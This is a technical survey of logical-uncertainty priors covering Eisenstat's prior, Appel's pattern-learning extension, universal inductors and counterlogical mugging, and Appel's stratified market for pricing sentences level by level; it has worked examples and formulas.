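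The limit depends on which theorems the reasoner eventually sees, but not on the order in which it sees them. A troll can delay convergence, but it can't change the limit unless it withholds some theorems forever. The limit always obeys propositional logic, and it is fully coherent if the reasoner eventually sees every truth of first-order logic. If the reasoner also sees every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limit is a probability distribution over complete theories that extend arithmetic.

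The previous section's argument about a troll that lists every theorem implies that any computable prior respecting propositional logic gives probability zero to all the theorems of arithmetic being true together. Before the limit, Eisenstat's reasoner is therefore always certain that nature will eventually assert a sentence that arithmetic refutes, although it never knows which one. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* uses this problem to argue against modelling beliefs with logic at all, though its author doesn't accept the conclusion.

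Convergence also guarantees little about the probabilities on any particular day. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) raise this in *Uniform Coherence* as a general weakness of methods that are coherent only in the limit.

### Why late sentences have little protection

The bounds constrain a sentence's probability only in proportion to the sentence's weight. Since all the weights add up to 1, fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ sentences can have a weight above $\varepsilon$. A commenter objected that the probabilities of all the others may still swing between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. These swings must eventually stop for each sentence because its probability converges, but convergence alone doesn't determine when.

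The ten-theorem example shows that such a fall can really happen. Reduce the weights of $A$ and "not $A$" to 1/1,000 each, and divide the rest equally among the other twenty sentences. The ten sentences "not $B_i$" now have a combined weight of 0.499. Once the troll has shown all ten implications, the probability of $A$ is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.001 + 0.499} = \frac{1}{501}.$$

In counterlogical mugging, paying breaks even at a probability of 1/11. The lower bound therefore guarantees that a troll can't talk the agent out of paying only if $\mu(A)$ is above 1/11, and at most ten sentences can have that much weight. A designer could reserve the weight for the most important sentences, but would have to know them when fixing the prior, and late sentences are the least likely to be included.

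The commenter was also troubled by having to single out a finite set. Arithmetic has infinite families of sentences that seem essentially the same, such as the instances of a general law, and it is unnatural to protect only a few of them.

A small weight also makes a probability slow to compute. If a sentence and its negation have a combined weight of $2^{-60}$, simulating the draws until one of them appears takes about $10^{18}$ draws on average, though other sentences may settle the question earlier. The prior assigns a probability to every late sentence, but computing it this way would take far longer than a time limit proportional to the sentence's length.

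### Predicting which theorems come next

Eisenstat's reasoner doesn't learn how its source chooses theorems. After seeing a thousand implications that all begin with the same $A$, it still expects the next sentence to be drawn from $\mu$. Most theorem provers don't draw their sentences from $\mu$, and a troll certainly doesn't.

A prior that predicted its source better would face the limit that Demski sketched in *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*. Suppose a reasoner is certain that its source asserts only truths, and gives some positive probability to the source being a program that lists every theorem of arithmetic. It must then give at least that probability to all the theorems being true together, which no computable prior that respects propositional logic can do.

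Eisenstat's prior avoids this conflict by making weaker predictions. A computable prior could do better than $\mu$ and still be coherent, but it couldn't become confident too quickly. If the source lists every theorem, the probabilities the reasoner assigns to being wrong at each step must sum to infinity. They could fall as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but not as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

In 2020, Demski returned to this problem in work on filtered evidence, evidence that someone has selected before passing it on. In his example, a listener hears claims from a speaker called Carol. He accepted a commenter's summary that the listener can't update perfectly on both a claim and the fact that Carol made it. To know why she made it, the listener might need to know everything she will say later. Demski stressed that the listener's hypotheses may include a perfect model of Carol. The difficulty is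 combining such a model with computable, coherent beliefs about what she describes.

### Learning patterns with Appel's extension

Eisenstat's prior is also poor at learning patterns in mathematics. Suppose the first thousand theorems say that bits 1 to 1,000 of some sequence are all 0. Truth tables don't connect these sentences to the one about bit 1,001. If $\mu$ is symmetric between 0 and 1, the probability that bit 1,001 is 0 remains 1/2.

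*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes an earlier modification of Demski's prior that handles patterns by drawing programs instead of single sentences. Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, and the procedure adds the whole list if it is consistent with everything accepted so far. This gives a positive probability to all of Peano arithmetic's infinitely many axioms being true at once. But checking a list for consistency requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any program will ever stop. The computable approximation searches for contradictions for a limited number of steps. That number is a tower of $t$ twos, each the exponent of the one before, and it has 19,729 digits when $t = 5$.

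Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, tried to combine pattern learning with the computability of Eisenstat's prior. Each of Appel's programs accepts or rejects a list of sentences, instead of printing sentences, and must do so within a time limit set by the list's length. Each program represents a possible constraint on the theorems, such as propositional consistency.

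In each round, the algorithm draws a program at random and runs it on every earlier stage of the list. If the program accepts them all in time, the algorithm adds it to a pool, and otherwise bans it. The algorithm then draws a sentence and runs each program in the pool on two versions of the list, one with the sentence added and one with its negation added.

Suppose the list has five sentences, and one of them says that a program $Q$ outputs the sentence $D$, "the trillionth digit of π is odd". The algorithm draws $D$, and the pool contains four programs with these example weights.

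| Program | Weight | List with $D$ | List with not $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| rejects lists where $Q$ outputs a sentence and the list denies it | 0.003 | accepts | rejects |
| rejects lists saying that any digit of π is odd | 0.001 | rejects | accepts |
| rejects propositional contradictions | 0.002 | accepts | accepts |
| rejects lists of more than five sentences | 0.001 | rejects | rejects |

The algorithm bans the last program because it rejects both versions. The third has no effect this round. The first two disagree, so the algorithm adds $D$ with probability 0.003/(0.003 + 0.001), or 3/4, and adds "not $D$" otherwise. It then removes the program on the losing side. (Appel's pseudocode doesn't cover the case where no program favours either side, but a fair coin would be a natural choice.)

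When the reasoner conditions on real theorems, a program that represents a true constraint stays in the pool, provided it never rejects both versions of a list. Any other program is removed the first time it disagrees with that program about a theorem. The programs' total weight is finite, so the weight of those that will disagree later shrinks towards zero. Appel argues that the reasoner would therefore eventually learn every constraint that a program can check within the time limit. The reasoner could also be uncertain about a logical formula too long to check by truth table, whereas Eisenstat's prior is certain of every propositional truth, however long it would take to verify.

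Appel's design gives up assigning positive probability to infinite lists. Computing a probability in a known time requires a point by which either $\phi$ or "not $\phi$" has almost certainly appeared. A program that prints an endless list might print $\phi$ after any given point, so there is no such guarantee. Appel thinks this obstacle is fundamental but not fatal, because such lists are mainly useful for learning to trust a program. After checking many of $Q$'s outputs, the reasoner can give more weight to the first constraint in the table and become confident in $D$ as soon as it learns that $Q$ outputs $D$. It can do this without giving positive probability to the whole infinite list of $Q$'s outputs, which it doesn't know in advance.

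The post supports these claims with pseudocode and informal arguments, some under the heading "Handwaving", but not with proofs. It doesn't show that the probabilities converge. Eisenstat's bounds no longer apply, because drawing $\phi$ doesn't guarantee that the algorithm adds it to the list. Appel mentions other problems, including programs whose verdicts depend on the order of the sentences, and false constraints that stay in the pool for a long time because they fail only in rare cases. The design is also poorly suited to predicting what the reasoner will see, because it needs $\phi$ or its negation to appear by a known time, even when the reasoner has good reason to expect neither for an astronomically long time.

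Appel later corrected one of the informal arguments. The original post suggested that a check much simpler than full propositional consistency would be enough for coherence in the limit. This check rejects any list that contains $\phi$ together with some sentences and a statement that those sentences imply "not $\phi$". But suppose a list contains $a$, $b$, "$a$ implies $D$" and "$b$ implies not $D$". The list passes the check because neither $D$ nor its negation is on it yet. Adding either one makes it fail, so the algorithm bans the check if it draws $D$. The reasoner can foresee such dead ends, so even after seeing the check hold for every theorem so far, it is nearly certain that the check will stop applying one day.

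As a possible repair, Appel proposed letting the process stop at a dead end and rescaling the probabilities of $\phi$ and "not $\phi$" to add up to 1. In a further note, Appel reported that a program can still approximate these probabilities in a known time, though with very loose bounds, and promised to write up the proof.

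## Conditioning an inductor that has seen no proofs

In 2016, two years before Demski presented Eisenstat's prior, Garrabrant proposed another way to give an agent a mathematical prior it could return to. The proposal uses a *universal inductor*, which is a logical inductor that is never given any theorems. The agent adds mathematical knowledge only afterwards, by conditioning on it.

### Beliefs about a string of bits

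A universal inductor has beliefs about an infinite string of bits that have no fixed meaning. Its atomic sentences have the form "bit $k$ is 1". Garrabrant's definition has two requirements:

1. On each day $n$, $P_n$ is a probability distribution over infinite bit strings. For any $n$ and any finite string $x$, a program can compute $P_n(x)$, the probability that the infinite string begins with $x$.
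2. The resulting prices form a logical inductor over the empty deductive process, which never outputs a sentence.

A standard inductor's prices need to obey the laws of probability only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which an inductor on day 17 prices "$\phi$ and $\psi$" at 12 cents but $\psi$ at only 1 cent. Dividing the first price by the second gives $\phi$ a conditional probability of 1,200%, so they cap conditional probabilities at 100%. A universal inductor never prices a conjunction above either of its parts, so its conditional probabilities never exceed 100% on any day. It also assigns a probability to every sentence on every day, including late sentences. Garrabrant stated that a construction similar to the original algorithm produces universal inductors, but he presented this and several other claims informally, without proofs.

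To use a universal inductor for arithmetic, we can let each bit stand for one arithmetical sentence and condition on the axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this works. If a program can efficiently write down the sentences $\psi_1, \psi_2, \dots$, then the prices

$$P_n(\phi \mid \psi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \psi_n), \qquad n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

form a logical inductor that accepts all of these sentences as axioms. The same universal inductor can therefore supply beliefs about Peano arithmetic or about set theory, depending on which axioms we condition on.

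Both the distribution and the evidence in this formula change every day. An agent that kept $P_{12}$ and conditioned it on more and more theorems would have an ordinary computable prior that respects propositional logic. As long as $P_{12}$ gave no theorem probability zero, a troll could push the agent's probabilities up and down as before.

### A prior to return to

Unlike a standard inductor, a universal inductor appears to keep the prior $P_n$ separate from the list of sentences it has been conditioned on. An agent could forget the parity of the trillionth digit of π by dropping that fact from the list.

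*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an agent built on this idea. One part of the agent works out logical facts. Another part chooses a policy for responding to them, using the universal inductor to value each policy without conditioning on those facts. The agent then applies the best policy to the facts it has found. This design was meant to make the agent pay in counterlogical mugging even after the first part had computed the digit, because the second part would still consider both parities possible.

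The design fails because, as an older theory of prediction explains, a universal inductor can learn the digits of π without receiving any theorems.

### Why every computable sequence gets positive probability

Suppose a computer runs a random program, with a fair coin flip deciding each bit of its input, and prints bits that it can't erase. Let $M(x)$ be the probability that its output begins with $x$. If some program of $\ell$ bits prints a particular infinite sequence, the random input begins with that program with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Therefore $M(x) \geq 2^{-\ell}$ for every initial segment $x$ of the sequence, however long $x$ is.

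$M$ is a *semimeasure*, which *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* defines as a function satisfying

$$M(x) \ge M(x0) + M(x1).$$

For a probability distribution the two sides would be equal, but here some probability is lost because some programs stop printing. $M$ is also *universal*, meaning that, up to a constant factor, it gives every string at least as much probability as any other semimeasure that a program can approximate from below. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010) notes that no computable distribution is universal among the computable distributions, which is one reason to use semimeasures.

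Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's limiting probabilities for unconstrained bits satisfy

$$P_\infty(x) > C \cdot M(x)$$

for some constant $C > 0$ and every finite string $x$. So every computable sequence has positive probability in the limit of a universal inductor.

$M$ could not replace the universal inductor, however. $P_\infty$ gives a positive probability to all the axioms of Peano arithmetic being true together, while $M$ gives this probability zero. If it didn't, random sampling could produce a complete, consistent extension of arithmetic with positive probability, which is impossible. As we condition $M$ on more and more axioms, their joint probability falls to zero and the conditional probabilities may misbehave. (The earlier result that a computable prior must also give all the theorems joint probability zero doesn't apply to $P_\infty$, because no program can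 compute it.)

Now let bit $k$ be 1 if the $k$-th digit of π is odd and 0 if it is even, and write $x_1, x_2, \dots$ for the true values. A program of some fixed length $\ell$ prints them all, so the probability of the first $n$ values never falls below $C \cdot 2^{-\ell}$. It also never rises as $n$ grows, because each further digit adds a condition, so it approaches some limit $q > 0$. For any later digit $m$,

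$$P_\infty(x_m \mid x_1 \dots x_n) \;\ge\; \frac{P_\infty(x_1 \dots x_m)}{P_\infty(x_1 \dots x_n)} \;\ge\; \frac{q}{P_\infty(x_1 \dots x_n)}.$$

The last fraction approaches 1 as $n$ grows and doesn't depend on $m$. For example, if $q$ is 0.0100 and the first $n$ values have probability 0.0101, the agent assigns at least 99% probability to every later digit's true parity. It reaches this confidence without conditioning on any axioms of arithmetic or any definition of π.

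*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) gives a related bound for $M$. On a computable sequence, the total probability that $M$ gives to wrong next bits is at most $\ell \ln 2$, where $\ell$ is the length of the shortest program for the sequence. If that program has 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 693, so $M$ can give the wrong parity a probability above 1/2 at most 1,386 times. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that such bounds extend to predictions several steps ahead.

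The argument covers every digit beyond some point, but it doesn't determine how long the initial segment has to be. A sequence that follows π everywhere except at the trillionth digit also has a short program, because "one trillion" is easy to describe. The agent might need more than a trillion digits before it became 99% confident about the rest, in which case the argument wouldn't cover the trillionth digit.

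### How the agent responds to Omega

Appel worked out what this means for counterlogical mugging, following a discussion with Demski. The agent uses $P_\infty$, conditioned on the first $n$ parities, to choose a policy for a much more distant digit. In Appel's version of the game, Omega pays $2 instead of $100 and asks for $1 instead of $10. If $p$ is the probability of the rewarding parity, a policy of paying is worth

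$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

dollars. Paying breaks even at $p = 1/3$, and at even odds it is worth 50 cents. But with a long enough initial segment, $p$ is close to 0 or 1. If the digit has the rewarding parity and $p$ is 0.99, paying is worth $1.97, so the agent adopts a policy of paying. If the digit has the losing parity and $p$ is 0.01, paying is worth −$0.97, so the agent adopts a policy of refusing.

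When the agent adopts the policy of paying, it expects never to have to pay, because it is almost certain that the digit has the rewarding parity, and Omega asks for money only when the digit has the other parity. The table compares three agents over many digits, half of each parity, assuming that Omega looks up the policy the agent has chosen.

| Agent | Digit has rewarding parity | Digit has losing parity | Average |
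|---|---|---|---|
| chooses a policy at even odds | $2 | −$1 | $0.50 |
| chooses a policy already knowing the digit | $2 | $0 | $1.00 |
| decides only when asked, knowing the digit | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Appel calls the second agent's result the best outcome because that agent collects every reward and never pays. But the universal inductor was supposed to let an agent that has computed the digit act like the agent in the first row, and it has not.

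One commenter objected that an inductor can't predict a digit too distant to compute efficiently, and that counterlogical mugging is about such digits. This is true of an inductor on a given day, but Appel's calculation uses the limit, where running time is unlimited. The daily probabilities for any particular digit approach the limiting ones, so if the limit gives the answer a high probability, the inductor will too from some day on. An agent can therefore stay ignorant of the digit only by limiting how long the inductor runs.

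### What Omega holds fixed

The second agent's success also depends on how Omega works out what the agent would have done. Appel illustrates this with an ordinary random bit. Omega pays $2 if the bit is 1 and the agent would have paid $1 had the bit been 0. Before choosing a policy, the agent may look at a clue, a second fair bit that matches the first 75% of the time.

If the agent doesn't look at the clue, it should pay, which is worth 50 cents. If it looks and the clue is 1, paying is worth $0.75 \times 2 - 0.25 \times 1$, or $1.25. If the clue is 0, paying is worth −$0.25, so the agent should refuse. Looking therefore raises the average to 62.5 cents.

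This assumes that the clue stays the same when Omega imagines the first bit being 0. If Omega also sets the clue to 0, an agent that pays only when the clue is 1 never gets the reward. It still pays $1 whenever the clue is 1 and the real bit is 0, which happens one time in eight. It loses 12.5 cents on average, so it should have chosen its policy without looking at the clue. Appel's more general result is that learning a fact before choosing a policy never lowers the expected payoff if the fact stays the same in Omega's imagined case. The proof assumes ordinary probability, so it doesn't strictly cover logical inductors.

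For a digit of π, it is unclear which facts Omega could hold fixed. The traders in a universal inductor include every efficient method of computing the digits. Some use algorithms that nobody has invented yet, some work on encrypted data, and some check their own operation for tampering. To make the inductor consistently believe in the wrong digit, Omega would have to alter all these traders and everything connected with them, and eventually all of mathematics.

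Suppose Omega alters only the computations it can recognise, the digit has the parity that earns the reward, and two inductors both predict it correctly. In inductor A, most of the money belongs to traders whose computations Omega can't recognise. When Omega imagines the other parity, A still believes the true one and adopts a policy of paying, so it gets the reward. In inductor B, Omega recognises and alters most of the computations. The altered B believes the other parity and refuses to pay, so B gets nothing. A and B have the same beliefs and policies in reality, but Omega treats them differently because of how they compute. Appel therefore considers the problem unfair, and concludes that logical updatelessness has more to do with controlling a predictor's computation than with caring about impossible worlds.

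This conclusion doesn't apply to every form of the problem. As a commenter pointed out, Omega alters nothing if it estimates the agent's chance of paying before anyone can compute the digit. An agent that learns the digit before choosing a policy always refuses to pay when the parity is the losing one, so Omega's estimate is close to zero and the agent's average falls from $1.00 to about $0. An agent that sticks to a policy of paying still averages about $0.50. An agent therefore benefits from not knowing the digit when it chooses its policy, and a universal inductor that has run for long enough can't provide that ignorance.

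### Uncertainty about theories and about computations

*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* attributes the failure to a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. A universal inductor models uncertainty about which theory describes the bits, but an updateless agent also needs to remain uncertain about the outputs of computations. Before any conditioning, a universal inductor is undecided between theories that disagree about a sentence, and an agent can return to that state. But the inductor's traders compute the digits of π even if it is given no arithmetic. Forgetting a theorem about the trillionth digit therefore achieves little if the traders can predict that digit from the ones before it.

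In the only reply to that post, a commenter defended the earlier research on complete theories as a useful analogy, arguing that uncertainty about what a halting oracle would output resembles uncertainty about a computation too long to run. The commenter agreed that it was time to move on from that research.

Stopping the inductor early leads to the opposite problem, since its prices on any early day may be worthless. Conditioning on nothing doesn't ensure a sensible probability either. A designer can make a bit's limiting probability 3%, or any other rational number strictly between 0 and 1, by adding a trader with a large budget who buys the bit below that price and sells it above. The resulting market is still a universal inductor. If the bit represents a sufficiently distant digit of π, conditioning on a long enough initial segment moves its probability close to 0 or 1, whatever value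 the designer chose.

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) describes universal inductors as an attempt to give an agent a prior to return to, and concludes that "they do not work for this purpose". Benson-Tilsen likewise says that logical induction doesn't clarify how to update on computations, a gap that a thin logical prior would have to fill.

Appel later took a more favourable view of logical updatelessness. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* argues that an agent should defer to its early mathematical beliefs. It relies on limiting thinking time, rather than hiding theorems, to keep later knowledge out of those beliefs.

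## A market that prices sentences level by level

An agent that defers to its early mathematical beliefs must be able to use them to answer new questions, but a standard logical inductor has only a finite list of prices from each day. In 2024, Appel argued for query mode and sketched a market that gives every sentence a price on every day. A program can calculate any of these prices when a question arises, even years later.

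### Traders that accept any sentence

A standard trader writes out its orders each day, so it can bet only on sentences it names. Appel's first idea is a trader that takes a sentence $\phi$ and a day $m$ as input and outputs a formula for the number of shares of $\phi$ to buy or sell that day. The formula may refer to the prices of other sentences. The trader must finish within a time polynomial in $m$ plus a constant multiple of the length of $\phi$, so it has slightly more time for longer sentences.

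Such a trader has an order for every sentence. A market can't run it, partly because the market must keep each trader within its budget.

If a trader can place infinitely many orders in one day, it may be impossible to compute their total cost. Suppose a trader bets on a sequence of bits, but only at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. At position $10^j$, it spends two dollars if a certain program stops after exactly $j$ steps, and nothing otherwise. The numeral for $10^j$ has $j+1$ digits, so the trader has roughly enough time to run the program for $j$ steps. To check whether the trader will stay within a one-dollar budget, the market would have to determine whether the program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for every program.

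The prices are also a problem. Garrabrant and colleagues use a brute-force search, which can test a list of prices against infinitely many worlds because only the sentences in the day's orders affect what those orders are worth. For $k$ sentences, checking $2^k$ combinations of true and false is enough.

Now suppose a trader bases its order for bit 1 on the price of bit 2, its order for bit 2 on the price of bit 3, and so on. The market then has no bit it can price first. Suitable prices exist, because the fixed-point theorem extends to infinitely many prices, but a search through finite lists won't find them. Appel describes this infinite problem as uncomputable.

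### Sorting sentences by length

Appel avoids both problems by restricting which prices a trader may use. Appel illustrates this with a version of Hilbert's hotel, an imaginary hotel with infinitely many rooms that mathematicians use to explain infinity. Appel's hotel has infinitely many floors, and each sentence of $n$ symbols has a room on floor $n$. A language with a finite alphabet has only finitely many sentences of each length, so every floor has finitely many rooms. The floors are the levels of a *stratified market*, in which prices at each level may depend only on that level and lower ones.

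A trader who bets on level $n$ on day $m$ may use a price only if it comes from level $n$ or lower and from day $m$ or earlier. An order for a ten-symbol sentence therefore can't depend on the price of a twenty-symbol sentence, even the previous day's price.

A trader begins each day on level 1, where the market's bank pays out any winnings. It bets there, leaves some of its remaining money for the next day, and takes the rest up to level 2, where it does the same. Its budget on any level is the money it brought from the level below plus the money it left there the day before. The market compares this budget with the cost of finitely many orders, without needing information about what the trader will do on higher levels. If a trader has spent everything by level 5, it can't bet on level 6 that day unless it left money there earlier.

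Each trader therefore consists of two programs. One chooses the orders, and the other, which Appel calls the budgeter, decides how much of the unspent money on each level to leave there and how much to carry up. When the deductive process proves a sentence, the bank calculates how many shares of it the trader bought and pays for them on level 1 the next day.

### One dollar, three levels and two days

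In Appel's simpler problem with a sequence of bits, for example, we can define the level of "bit $k$ is 1" as the number of digits in $k$. Level 1 then has 9 sentences, level 2 has 90 and level 3 has 900.

The table shows one trader that starts with $1 and bets only on bits 7, 42 and 365. Other traders take the opposite side of its bets. After trading closes on day 1, the deductive process proves that bit 42 is 1. All amounts are in dollars.

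| Day | Level | Available | Bet | Spent | Left on level | Carried up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 shares of bit 7 at 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.5 shares of bit 42 at 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.6 shares of bit 365 at 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | none | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.70 | none | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 1 share of bit 365 at 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

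The trader's half share of bit 42 is worth 50 cents once the proof arrives. The bank pays this on level 1 on day 2. With the 30 cents it left there the day before, the trader now has 80 cents on level 1 and can move some of it up to bet on bit 365.

At the end of day 2, the trader has 60 cents spread over the three levels. It also owns half a share of bit 7 and 1.6 shares of bit 365. If the deductive process later proves that bit 7 is 0, the half share becomes worthless, but no budget has to change, because the market already counted those 20 cents as spent.

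Selling works similarly. Whoever sells the trader a share of bit 365 on day 2 receives 35 cents and owes a dollar if the bit turns out to be 1. The seller could therefore lose 65 cents, so the market deducts this amount from the seller's budget on level 3.

A trader can also move money down to level 1 by buying shares in a long sentence that is obviously true. If it spends five dollars on five shares, the bank pays it five dollars on level 1 once the deductive process proves the sentence. The trader can't use the money until then.

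### Calculating one price

The trader in the table assumes that bit 365 is as likely to be 1 as bits 7 and 42 are on average. If $a$ is the average of today's prices for those two bits and $x$ is the price of bit 365, the trader orders $4(a - x)$ shares. Suppose one other trader bets on bit 365 and orders $4(0.10 - x)$ shares, whatever the other prices are.

On day 2, let bit 7 cost 20 cents and bit 42 a dollar, so that $a$ is 0.60. The two orders cancel when

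$$4(0.60 - x) + 4(0.10 - x) = 0,$$

which gives $x = 0.35$. At that price, the first trader buys one share and the second sells one. If the first trader had only 20 cents on level 3, the market would have to shrink its order, and the price would be lower.

The market could set this price because it had already set the prices on levels 1 and 2. To price bit 365 on day 2, a program solves six problems in order: levels 1, 2 and 3 for day 1, then the same levels for day 2. Each is a finite search like the one in the standard algorithm. When the program reaches level 3, the prices from lower levels and earlier days are already fixed, and it never has to compute anything at level 4 or above.

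Payouts can make a price depend indirectly on a higher level, even though no trader's formula mentions that level. For example, the trader's budget on level 1 on day 2 includes 50 cents from bit 42, so before the program can price anything on level 1 that day, it must work out how many shares of bit 42 the trader bought on level 2 the day before. The calculation still ends, because the deductive process has proved only finitely many sentences by any given day and each payout depends only on earlier trades.

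The searches also need suitable margins of error. A standard inductor permits the combined trader a smaller gain each day. The stratified market has infinitely many levels each day, so the permitted gain must also shrink from level to level. A limit of $2^{-(n+m)}$ dollars on level $n$ on day $m$ would work, since these limits add up to one dollar over all levels and days. Appel doesn't spell out this step.

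The day-2 price of bit 365 is the same whenever an agent computes it, because it depends only on the traders active on day 2, the limited computing time each trader has, and the proofs available by then. A later agent with a faster computer will find the same price sooner. This removes the worry that beliefs held as a program might become better informed on a better computer.

But the time limit applies only to the traders. Calculating the prices can take enormously longer, because it has to find all the prices on a level together. On level 3, checking a single list of 900 prices could mean going through $2^{900}$ (a 271-digit number) combinations of true and false. One trillion has 13 digits, so the bit at the trillionth position is on level 13 with about nine trillion others. Finding an early price for the trillionth digit of π this way would take far more work than computing the digit.

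One of Appel's objections to a standard inductor was that it would need unrealistic computing power to track what traders spend on exponentially many possible questions. The hotel version still has this problem, because the market has to add up the cost of all the orders on a level, and the number of sentences on a level grows exponentially with their length.

### Dependency structures

Sorting by length is only one way to keep each calculation finite. A designer might instead put all sentences of up to twenty symbols on one level, so that orders for short sentences can use the prices of slightly longer ones. Appel therefore defines a general *dependency structure*, made up of a set $P$ and a function $c$.

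The elements of $P$ are called nodes. Each node represents a batch of prices that the market finds together. $P$ is countably infinite and has a partial order, which means that a node may be above, below or unrelated to another. The function $c$ assigns each sentence on each day to a node. An order for $\phi$ on day $n$ may use the price of $\psi$ on day $m$ if $c(\psi, m) \le c(\phi, n)$. There are five conditions:

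1. Every node has only finitely many nodes below it.
2. Every node has another node above it.
3. Every node contains at least one sentence and at most finitely many.
4. If $c(\psi, m) \le c(\phi, n)$, then $m \le n$.
5. For every day, one of that day's nodes is below all its other nodes.

In the hotel, a node is a pair $(n, m)$ of a length and a day, and $c(\phi, m) = (|\phi|, m)$, where $|\phi|$ is the length of $\phi$. One pair is at or below another if neither its length nor its day is greater.

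Condition 1 holds because only $nm$ pairs are at or below $(n, m)$, counting the pair itself. Without it, bit 7's price could depend on bit 42's, bit 42's on bit 365's, and so on without end.

Condition 3 holds because there are finitely many sentences of each length. If a node could contain infinitely many sentences, the market would again have to solve for infinitely many prices at once and add up infinitely many orders within that node. Appel considers conditions 1 and 3 the most important.

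The hotel needs a small adjustment because no node may be empty. An empty node would have no prices to set and would not belong to any day. The shortest sentences of arithmetic, such as "0 = 0", have three symbols, so the lowest level should be level 3. Every higher level contains sentences, because adding "not" to the front of a sentence makes it one symbol longer.

Condition 4 holds because the order on pairs compares their days. It also ensures that all sentences in a node belong to the same day. If day-1 prices could depend on day-2 prices, proofs that arrived on day 2 could affect them, and the agent would no longer be consulting its day-1 beliefs. The payouts could also become circular, since the money a trader has on day 2 depends on what it bought on day 1.

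Conditions 2 and 5 are about how money moves. In the hotel, both $(n+1, m)$ and $(n, m+1)$ are above $(n, m)$, so condition 2 holds. If some node had nothing above it, any money that reached it and wasn't spent there would be stuck.

Condition 5 holds because the lowest level is below all the others. The bank can therefore pay out winnings at that one level, and a trader can take them from there to any sentence. Suppose instead that the hotel had two wings, one for sentences about π and one for all others, and no node in either wing was above or below a node in the other. This arrangement would satisfy the first four conditions, but if the bank paid a trader in one wing, the trader could never use that money in the other.

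To describe how money moves in general, Appel sketches a proof that every node $x$ has at least one *child*, a node above $x$ with no other node in between. Some node $z$ is above $x$ by condition 2, and only finitely many nodes lie between them by condition 1, so either $z$ or one of those nodes is a child of $x$. Each node also has finitely many parents, so the money it receives from them is a finite sum.

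In the hotel, the children of $(n, m)$ are the next level on the same day and the same level on the next day. Money left on a level therefore goes to a child, just as money carried up does, and the budgeter only has to set the fraction that each child gets. For example, the trader in the table had 80 cents after betting on level 1 on day 1. It sent 37.5% to level 1 on day 2 and 62.5% to level 2 on day 1.

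These conditions don't require the dependency structure to be computable, but to run the market, a program must be able to find each sentence's node and list the nodes below it. This is easy when the structure is based on length or day.

The definition also permits arrangements that require far fewer prices than the hotel, although Appel doesn't discuss them. One is to group the bits by all but the last digit of their positions. Bits 360 to 369 form one group, which is above the group of bits 30 to 39, which in turn is above bits 1 to 9. Each node is one of these groups on a particular day. All five conditions hold, and no node has more than ten sentences. To price bit 365 on day 2, the program needs three groups for each day, plus the group containing bit 42 on day 1 to work out the payout, so it has to find 68 prices instead of 1,998. For the trillionth bit, it needs only 13 groups for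 each day, not counting any needed to work out payouts.

Grouping the bits this way restricts the traders more. Bit 42 is no longer below bit 365, so the trader in the example couldn't use bit 42's price when betting on bit 365. A trader must also divide its money between branches, and money that goes to the group of bits 30 to 39 can reach bits 40 to 49 only through a payout.

A similar arrangement would suit an updateless agent, which needs to answer questions about long records of observations. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* proposes that the early agent estimate only how an action in each later situation affects its own expected utility, without tracking the action's effects on every other situation. For records of 100 yes-or-no observations, this cuts the number of estimates per action from roughly $2^{200}$ to $2^{100}$. If each record is above all the shorter records it extends, the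 market can price a question about a 100-observation record by working through 101 nodes for each day (including the empty record and again leaving aside payouts), without visiting the other records of the same length.

### What Appel has published

The stratified market is a sketch in a forum post. Appel defines dependency structures and argues informally that a program can compute both the prices and the budgets. But Appel doesn't define what it would mean for one of the new traders to exploit the market, or prove that none of them can.

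The theorems about standard inductors therefore don't automatically apply. Even a proof that the new traders can't exploit the market wouldn't show that the market meets the original criterion, because the new traders, unlike standard ones, can't base their orders on the prices of longer sentences.

The post is the fifth in a series about UDT1.01, Appel's planned version of updateless decision theory for agents with limited computing power. In the opening post of *UDT1.01*, Appel, writing as Diffractor (2024), announced ten parts and introduced the series as a current best attempt, "with an algorithm in the eighth post". By Appel's account, the original goal was to help Demski and a colleague turn updateless decision theory into an algorithm with provable properties. Appel "didn't quite succeed" but could see the outlines of such an algorithm.

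The market was meant to supply UDT1.01's mathematical beliefs. Appel writes in *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the fourth post, that the market felt like a critical step but "wasn't quite enough" to plug a logical inductor into UDT1.01. In the fifth post, Appel reports getting lost in technical details while trying to make an inductor work with the algorithm, and encourages others to take up the problem.

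According to its description, *UDT1.01* will present the algorithm in its eighth post. But in December 2025 the index listed only the first five posts, and no later ones appear to have followed.

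## What the stratified market cannot guarantee

Appel also notes that traders in the stratified market can't make some of the bets that keep a standard inductor's beliefs consistent, and that on any given day the prices of very long sentences may be worthless.

### A bet that the levels rule out

Let $U$ be an agent's utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let a share in $U$ pay $U$ dollars. A standard inductor sells shares only in sentences, but a trader can assemble something very close to a share in $U$. Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value of $U$ on day $n$ as

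$$E_n(U) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac1n\, P_n(\text{“}U > i/n\text{”}).$$

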